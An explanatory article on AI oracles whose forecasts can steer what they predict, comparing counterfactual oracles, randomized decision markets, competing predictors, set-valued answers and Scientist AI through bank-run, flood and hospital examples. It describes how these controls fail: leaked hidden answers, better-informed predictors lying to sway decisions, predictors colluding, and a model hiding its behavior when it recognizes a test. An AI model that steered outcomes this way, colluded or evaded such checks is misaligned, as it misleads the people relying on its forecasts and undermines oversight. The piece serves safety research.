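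A test from *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) could be adapted to check whether a randomizing oracle still steers outcomes. The paper introduced simple "unit tests" for whether a learning method makes a system exploit its influence on its future data. In the main test, the system plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own past and future selves. Cooperating lowers its reward now but raises it in the next round, so a system that maximizes only its present reward should never cooperate. Some systems failed the test by cooperating, even though their training was supposed to optimize only the present reward.

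*Testing for consequence blindness in LLMs using the HI ADS* proposes applying the test to language models but reports no results. It is hard to tell a language model its goal without affecting its behavior. A prompt might lead it to imitate a scheming character from its training data, and a capable model might recognize the test and hide what it would otherwise do. The proposal therefore favors fine-tuning the model on the task, rewarding it only for the current round.

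The bank run would suit such an experiment. Researchers could train one copy of a forecaster on simulated runs that its forecasts don't affect, and another on runs that its forecasts influence according to the formula. If the second copy's forecasts settled near 10% or 90%, they would be self-consistent, while forecasts near 3% or 100% would suggest steering. Researchers could then test both copies on a different kind of event, with a new response function, to see whether either had learned a general habit of steering.

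## Other ways to stop an AI oracle from steering

An AI oracle steers because its score depends on events that its own answers influence. Randomizing the answers doesn't remove that dependence. Some proposals remove it by randomizing something else, such as which answers count towards the score, and others use no randomness.

### Scoring only the answers nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke proposed the counterfactual oracle in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (2017). It earns rewards only for answers that nobody reads. For each question, a random device hides the answer with a small probability. If the device hides the answer, an automated system waits for the outcome and scores the answer. Otherwise, the operator shuts the oracle down with a reward of zero before anyone reads the answer.

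Suppose the oracle has to estimate a quantity F, such as a company's profit. Let e be the probability that the device hides its answer o, and let S be a proper scoring rule. The oracle's expected reward is

e × (the expected value of S(F, o) when nobody reads o).

An answer that nobody reads can't affect F, so the oracle does best by reporting what it expects F to be in that case. A smaller e shrinks the reward but leaves the best answer unchanged. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) represents the design as a diagram with two copies of the world. People read the answer in only one copy, and the reward depends entirely on the other.

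The oracle therefore forecasts what would happen without its forecast. If the bank has a 20% chance of a run when the newspaper prints nothing, the oracle answers 20%. Printing this lowers the true chance to 15.8%, so the forecast is off by about four points, but the oracle had no reason to choose it for its effect on depositors.

Such an answer exists even when no self-consistent one does. Without a forecast, the town by the river would do nothing and flood, so the oracle announces a 100% chance of a flood. The town then puts up sandbags, and the river stays within its banks. The forecast was false, but it gave the town the warning it needed. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks usually want self-defeating predictions like this one.

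The hospital from the previous section would benefit too. Its patients have a 90% chance of dying without extra care, so the oracle forecasts 90%, they receive the care, and 20% die. If the device hides 1% of the answers and those patients go without the care, the overall death rate is 20.7%, compared with 70% under the imposed mixture of 70% and 71% forecasts.

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the design with a small neural network that forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody saw the forecasts, the profits ranged from 0 to 25. If a forecast was published, the company made 70% of the profit it would otherwise have made, plus 60% of the forecast. The network learned only from hidden forecasts, and its error on those fell to zero, but its published forecasts were still too low by an average of 3.75. For a company that would have made 6, it forecast 6, and the company made 7.8.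 The self-consistent forecast was 10.5.

### How hidden answers leak

The design fails if people find another way to get the hidden answer. Suppose the device hides the forecast for the bank, and the newspaper then asks a second oracle. Depositors read the second answer, so the first oracle's score depends on how they react to it. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn operators never to do this. Rubi and Johannes think operators probably will, perhaps by rephrasing the question, because they want an answer every time.

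The same thing happens if two newspapers each have their own counterfactual oracle and depositors read one forecast when the other is missing. Each oracle earns its reward only when its own forecast is hidden, and depositors then react to the other oracle's forecast. If that forecast is p, the best answer is therefore f(p). For the bank run, both oracles can be giving their best answers only if both forecast 10%, both forecast 60% or both forecast 90%. These are the self-consistent forecasts that the design was meant to avoid, and the design doesn't determine which one the public will read.

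Training is also slow. If the device hides 1% of answers, the oracle needs about 100,000 questions to get 1,000 scored examples, and the operator has to do without those 1,000 answers. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* proposes a variant in which the hiding happens only in the oracle's model of the world, so people can read every answer. However, this variant lacks the direct check that real hidden cases provide.

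Heitzig's more basic objection is that someone who reads the answer is no longer in the world it describes. This hardly matters to the town, which wants to know what will happen if it does nothing. But the startup founder's investors will read the forecast, so what happens may be far from what would have happened without it. Other imaginary worlds don't clearly work better. Rubi and Johannes consider asking what would happen if the oracle didn't exist, but people in that world would have a reason to build another one. If no oracle could exist there, the answers might be of little use in a world that has oracles.

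Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, can choose only from a short list of answers that its operators consider safe. This uses no randomness and prevents the oracle from writing a persuasive message, but it does little about self-fulfilling forecasts. If the list for the bank contained only 10% and 90%, the oracle's choice could still determine whether the bank was likely to fail.

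### Testing actions at random

When a forecast affects events through one person's decision, that person can ask for a separate forecast for each possible action. The hospital would ask how likely a patient is to die with extra care and without it. Each forecast assumes a particular choice by the hospital, so announcing the forecast can't change whether it is correct. Robin Hanson proposed decision markets for such forecasts in 1999. People would bet on the results of each action, and the decision-maker would take the most promising action and cancel the bets on the others.

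Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm showed in 2010 that this gives forecasters a new reason to lie. In the hospital, 20% of patients die with care and 90% without it. An honest forecast has an expected squared error of 0.16 if the hospital gives the care and 0.09 if it doesn't, because deaths without care are easier to predict. As Hudson points out, the oracle scores best by forecasting a death rate of 90% without care and a higher rate with it. The hospital then withholds the care, so nobody checks the false forecast.

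A market creates a further problem because it pays people for improving on earlier forecasts. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) describes a company that will invest in either solar or wind energy, whichever seems more likely to be profitable. The market gives solar a 2/3 chance and wind a 2/5 chance. The last expert to trade agrees about wind but believes that solar has only a 1/3 chance. If the expert reports this honestly, the company chooses wind, and the expert earns nothing because they didn't improve the wind forecast. If the expert also claims that wind is hopeless, the company chooses solar, and the expert expects to earn 2/9 for correcting the solar forecast.

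In 2011, Chen, Kash and colleagues, in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, showed how to remove both incentives. The decision-maker takes every action with some positive probability and divides each score by the probability of the action taken. Suppose the hospital follows the forecasts 99% of the time and does the opposite 1% of the time. The oracle then has these expected penalties:

| Forecasts with and without care | No random choice | Random choice, ordinary penalty | Random choice, reweighted penalty |
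|---|---|---|---|
| 20% and 90% (honest) | 0.160 | 0.159 | 0.250 |
| 95% and 90% | 0.090 | 0.096 | 0.813 |

Choosing at random isn't enough, because the lie still has the lower ordinary penalty. Reweighting works because each action's probability cancels. If the hospital takes an action only 1% of the time, the penalty for that action's forecast counts a hundred times as much when it does. On average, the oracle receives the full penalty for both forecasts whichever action is more common, so it can't gain by changing the hospital's decision. Chen and colleagues compare this to a teaching assistant who has time to grade only one question on each exam. Students have no reason to neglect any question if those less likely to be graded carry correspondingly more weight.

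### What the random action costs

Always giving the care would lead to 2,000 deaths per 10,000 patients. Each patient who goes without it at random has a 70-point higher chance of dying. The hospital can make this rarer, but the penalties then become more extreme:

| Chance of withholding care at random | Extra deaths per 10,000 patients | Penalty for an honest forecast if a patient survives without care |
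|---|---|---|
| 1% | 70 | 81 |
| 0.1% | 7 | 810 |
| 0.01% | 0.7 | 8,100 |

Chen and colleagues proved that the decision-maker's worst possible loss grows without limit as the random choice becomes rarer. An AI system in training would also need more and more data, because nearly all the information about the rare action would come from a few enormous penalties.

The decision-maker can't exclude any action from the lottery, however dangerous. Suppose two experts disagree only about an action that the decision-maker will never take. Any given report has the same expected score for both experts, so no scoring rule can make honesty the only best choice for each of them. Chen and colleagues admit that a manager who promises to hire the worse candidate now and then is "simply not credible". A hospital that promised to withhold effective care would also be hard to believe, and few people would want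 it to keep the promise.

*Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) explores ways to avoid this requirement. *Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* (2021) finds one for experts who all report at the same time. If they are unsure what the others will report, each has to allow for every possible decision, so the decision-maker can follow a fixed rule instead of using a lottery. This approach is less promising for AI oracles, because copies of one model may be able to predict each other's reports.

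A single expert can also recommend an action and receive a share of the benefits. An oracle that earned a reward for every surviving patient would recommend the extra care, and the hospital would never have to act at random. But the hospital would have to put a value on every result it cares about, and the oracle would have a stake in what happens. Designers turned to oracles largely to avoid both of these problems.

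### Making predictors compete

Hudson removes the incentive to steer by having two or more predictors compete. Each predictor's score is its accuracy score minus the others' average accuracy score, both measured on the action taken. With two predictors and squared error, each receives the other's error minus its own. An easily predicted action improves both accuracy scores equally, so neither predictor gains from it.

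Hudson's main theorem assumes that all the predictors know the true probabilities. The decision-maker considers only the most favorable forecast for each action and takes the action that looks best. Honesty by everyone is then an equilibrium, and in every equilibrium the decision-maker takes the action they would prefer if they knew the truth. The reasoning has two parts, which the hospital can illustrate:

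- Suppose both predictors make the better action look bad by forecasting 95% deaths with care. The hospital withholds the care, and both score zero. If one switches to the honest 20%, the hospital uses that forecast and gives the care. The honest predictor's expected score is then its rival's error minus its own, 0.7225 − 0.16 = 0.5625.
- Suppose both make the worse action look good by forecasting 10% deaths without care. If one switches to the honest 90%, the hospital still uses the other's 10% and withholds the care. The honest predictor now expects a score of 0.64.

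In both cases, someone can profit by telling the truth, so the lies can't be an equilibrium. Hudson also proved that no other kind of scoring rule can achieve this without favoring particular outcomes, so honest conditional forecasts are unlikely to arise by accident.

The hospital never has to withhold care, but it learns less than it would from random tests. Forecasts for actions it doesn't take don't affect the score, so they may be wrong. A decision-maker who wants honest forecasts for several actions can choose among them at random. Unlike a decision market's lottery, this one can leave out every action that would be unacceptable if its true consequences were known.

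The list of actions also has to be detailed enough. In Hudson's example, a diner asks how enjoyable lunch would be at each nearby restaurant but doesn't specify a dish, so the predictors' answers can still influence what the diner orders. Adding every dish could make the list very long, but the decision-maker can repeatedly compare one half of the remaining options with the other. With 1,000 possible lunches, this takes about ten comparisons.

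### Competition in a toy world

Hudson tested competition with the small neural networks described in the previous section. Besides the eight actions, the setup had eight outcomes and eight variables describing the circumstances. In one version, each network competed with an exact copy of itself. In another, Hudson got two slightly different forecasts from each network by using dropout, which switches off random parts of the network.

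Networks that competed from the start became more accurate about all eight actions, and the simulated person's results kept improving. Without competition, steering reinforced itself, because the worse a network's forecast for an action became, the more the network could gain from making sure the person didn't take that action.

Competition also helped networks that had already learned to steer. Competing against an exact copy worked about as well as cutting the part of the gradient that runs through the person's choice. This makes sense because the scores of two identical forecasters cancel out no matter what the person does, so neither gains by influencing the choice. Only competition with dropout did better than cutting the gradient. It also appeared to do better than competition against an exact copy, but that difference was not statistically significant. Hudson suspects that dropout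 helped because the slightly different forecasts led the person to try a wider range of actions.

The theory's weakest point is its assumption that all predictors have the same information. Suppose a hospital has two treatments, and both predictors know that 30% of patients die with the first. One predictor knows that 40% die with the second, while the other believes the figure is 60%. If both are honest, the hospital uses the first treatment and both score zero. But if the better-informed predictor claims that only 29% die with the second, the hospital uses the second treatment and an extra 10% of patients die. That predictor expects to gain 0.04 − 0.0121, or about 0.028, because its false forecast is still closer to the truth than its rival's honest one.

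Competition between predictors removes only the reasons to steer that come from their scores. They can't increase their combined score by colluding, since it is always zero. But if they shared some other goal, they could both exaggerate the danger of the extra care without losing any score.

### Answering with a set

Heitzig has the oracle report every probability that its answer could bring about, so it doesn't have to choose among them. For the founder's startup, however, reporting the three accurate forecasts together (10%, 80% and 90%) might lead to some other probability, such as 41%.

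Let f(C) be the chance of success after people hear the set C. A simple requirement is that f(C) belong to C. The sets {10%} and {90%} both meet it but don't overlap, so there is no single smallest answer, and the oracle would still have to choose between them. The requirement also allows the useless answer "between 0% and 100%".

Heitzig's stronger requirement covers cases where people act on only part of an answer. Someone who hears "10% to 30%" may decide that 20% is about right. For any set C, let F(C) contain f(D) for every subset D of C. Heitzig calls C strongly self-consistent if F(C) = C, meaning that C contains exactly the probabilities that could result from people acting on any part of it.

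The smallest such set always exists, however abruptly people respond. The proof uses the fact that enlarging C can only enlarge F(C), because a larger set has more subsets:

1. Consider all the sets C for which F(C) lies inside C. There is at least one, the set of all probabilities from 0% to 100%.
2. Let K contain only the probabilities that belong to every one of these sets. K lies inside each C, so F(K) lies inside each F(C), and therefore inside each C. Hence F(K) lies inside K.
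3. Applying F again shows that F(F(K)) lies inside F(K). So F(K) is itself one of the sets in the first step, and K must lie inside it.
4. K and F(K) therefore lie inside each other, which means that they are equal. Any other strongly self-consistent set is also one of the sets in the first step, so it contains K.

This is a case of Tarski's theorem, which is also why a response that never falls always has a fixed point. The empty set is a subset of every set, so F(K) always includes f(∅), the chance of success if the oracle gives no answer. K therefore can't be empty.

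In the flood example, suppose the town does nothing if it gets no answer and puts up sandbags if any number in the answer exceeds 50%. With no answer, the flood is certain, so the set must include 100%. If the oracle reports 100%, the town puts up sandbags and prevents the flood, so the set must also include 0%. The town still puts up sandbags if the answer is "0% or 100%", so no other number is needed and the oracle reports that set. The same set avoided the contradiction in Caie's proposition. Residents learn from it that the outcome is certain, but not which outcome it will be.

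### The price in vagueness

In Heitzig's startup example, the chance of success is 40% if the oracle gives no answer, and an ambiguous answer moves the chance towards that figure. Announcing 40% reduces the chance to 31%, announcing 31% reduces it to 23%, and so on towards 10%. The smallest strongly self-consistent set contains everything from 10% to about 26%, plus isolated points reaching up to 40%. It leaves out 80% and 90%, even though either would be accurate if announced.

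Heitzig therefore proposes another rule, under which the oracle reports the smallest strongly self-consistent set that includes all the accurate single forecasts. For the startup, this set is the whole range from 10% to 90%, which is of little use to an investor. In the model, announcing it gives the startup about a 41% chance of success, almost the same as if the oracle gave no answer.

The results are simpler if the oracle can report only intervals, the response to single forecasts is continuous and never falls as the forecast rises, and reporting an interval never leads to a result outside the range that reporting its individual values would produce. The oracle's answer then runs from the chance with no forecast to the fixed point that repeated updating would reach. For a bank, the answer would be "10% to 20%" if the chance of a run is 20% when the newspaper prints nothing, and "70% to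 90%" if that chance is 70%. If the endpoints are whole percentages, the calculation ends after at most about 100 steps, because each step before the last widens the interval by at least one point.

The rule leaves the oracle no choice among accurate forecasts, but its answer can still do harm. A bank with a 70% chance of a run may be worse off if the newspaper prints "70% to 90%" than if it prints nothing. The oracle also has to estimate how people would react to many possible answers, but only the answer it gives produces evidence. Heitzig leaves open how to make the other estimates reliable.

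### Separating prediction from publication

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which proposes Scientist AI, acknowledges that even an oracle with no goals can change the outcomes it predicts. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes in more detail how the system would separate prediction from publication. A predictor estimates probabilities, and a scaffold of ordinary program code determines what to publish.

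The predictor learns from a fixed dataset. The developers first convert most of its text into statements about who said what. "The bank is about to fail" becomes "a newspaper wrote that the bank is about to fail", and whether the bank is about to fail becomes a separate question with its own probability. The conversion is meant to teach the predictor to explain what people say instead of imitating them. Because training has to ignore the results of published answers, the developers can't use those results to choose between versions of the predictor either. They can add later events to the data for a new predictor, but only as ordinary observations.

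For the bank, the scaffold would query the predictor for the probability of a run if the newspaper printed 10%, 20%, and so on. Each query treats the printed figure as imposed from outside, so it has a definite answer and the predictor doesn't have to find a fixed point. In effect, the predictor estimates the response function f. The scaffold then looks for figures that would be correct if printed and uses written rules to choose among them.

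Another rule blocks an answer if publishing it, rather than withholding it, would raise the predicted odds of a specified harm by more than a set factor. Suppose the chance of a run is 20% without a forecast, which is odds of 1 to 4. Publishing a forecast of 90% would multiply the odds by 36, publishing 60% would multiply them by 6, and publishing 10% would reduce them. If the rule blocks any answer that more than doubles the odds, only the 10% forecast remains.

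Bengio and colleagues suggest that when no forecast is self-consistent, the scaffold can publish one that comes close. In the flood example, the closest is 50%, which lets the river flood every year. The rule against harmful answers wouldn't block it, because the river also floods if the system publishes nothing. The system would publish 51% and keep the town dry only if the people who write the rules had decided in advance to accept slightly more error in exchange for less harm.

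Heitzig's sets could provide a rule for choosing among self-consistent forecasts without judgment about harm. They don't fit the design perfectly, because the scaffold publishes a single answer.

### How strong the safety argument is

A predictor might become dangerous even though nothing in its training rewards it for steering. Bengio and colleagues bound the probability of this by the product of two numbers. The first is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of accuracy before training, when the network's parameters are still random. The second is the largest factor by which training could increase that share. If one predictor in a billion were dangerous and training could make such predictors a thousand times as common, the chance of ending up with one would be at most one in a million.

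Those figures are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones. Bengio and colleagues argue that the share is tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated errors or very large ones. They expect the factor to be small because training does not directly favor predictors that cause harm. The argument is plausible for a long, complicated plot but weaker for a bank run, which a single moderately wrong forecast could trigger.

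The guarantee also doesn't cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse, or agents that people build on top of the predictor. It applies to one predictor at a time, so the problem of several oracles reading each other's answers remains open. Bengio and colleagues specify what converting text into statements must achieve, but they don't give a complete method for doing it.

### What each approach leaves to the system

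None of these approaches removes every opportunity for an AI system to influence events, and each requires people to make decisions that an ordinary oracle might have made for them:

| Approach | What the system could still influence | What people have to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual oracle | The wording of its answers, and events that depend on other published forecasts | How often to hide answers, and how to avoid asking again |
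| Decision market with random actions | Nothing it could gain from, if the reweighting is correct and it cares only about its score | How much harm to risk in testing bad actions |
| Competing predictors | The choice of action, if one predictor knows more than the others | Which actions to list, and which results they prefer |
| Set-valued answers | The set, through its estimates of how people would react | Which kind of set to use, and how to act on a vague answer |
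| Scientist AI | The published answer, through its estimates of reactions and harm | The rules for publishing, and which harms to block |

The decision market gives the system the least discretion because it eventually tests every forecast. That makes it attractive when no option is very bad, such as when choosing which of two similar routes to recommend. When some options are dangerous, competition between predictors seems better, provided they have nearly the same information.

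Set-valued answers and Scientist AI take the choice of forecast away from the system, but they rely on its estimates of how people would react to forecasts that nobody has published. For example, a newspaper can't fully check the predicted effect of printing a 90% chance of a bank run without printing it, which could cause the run it wants to prevent.
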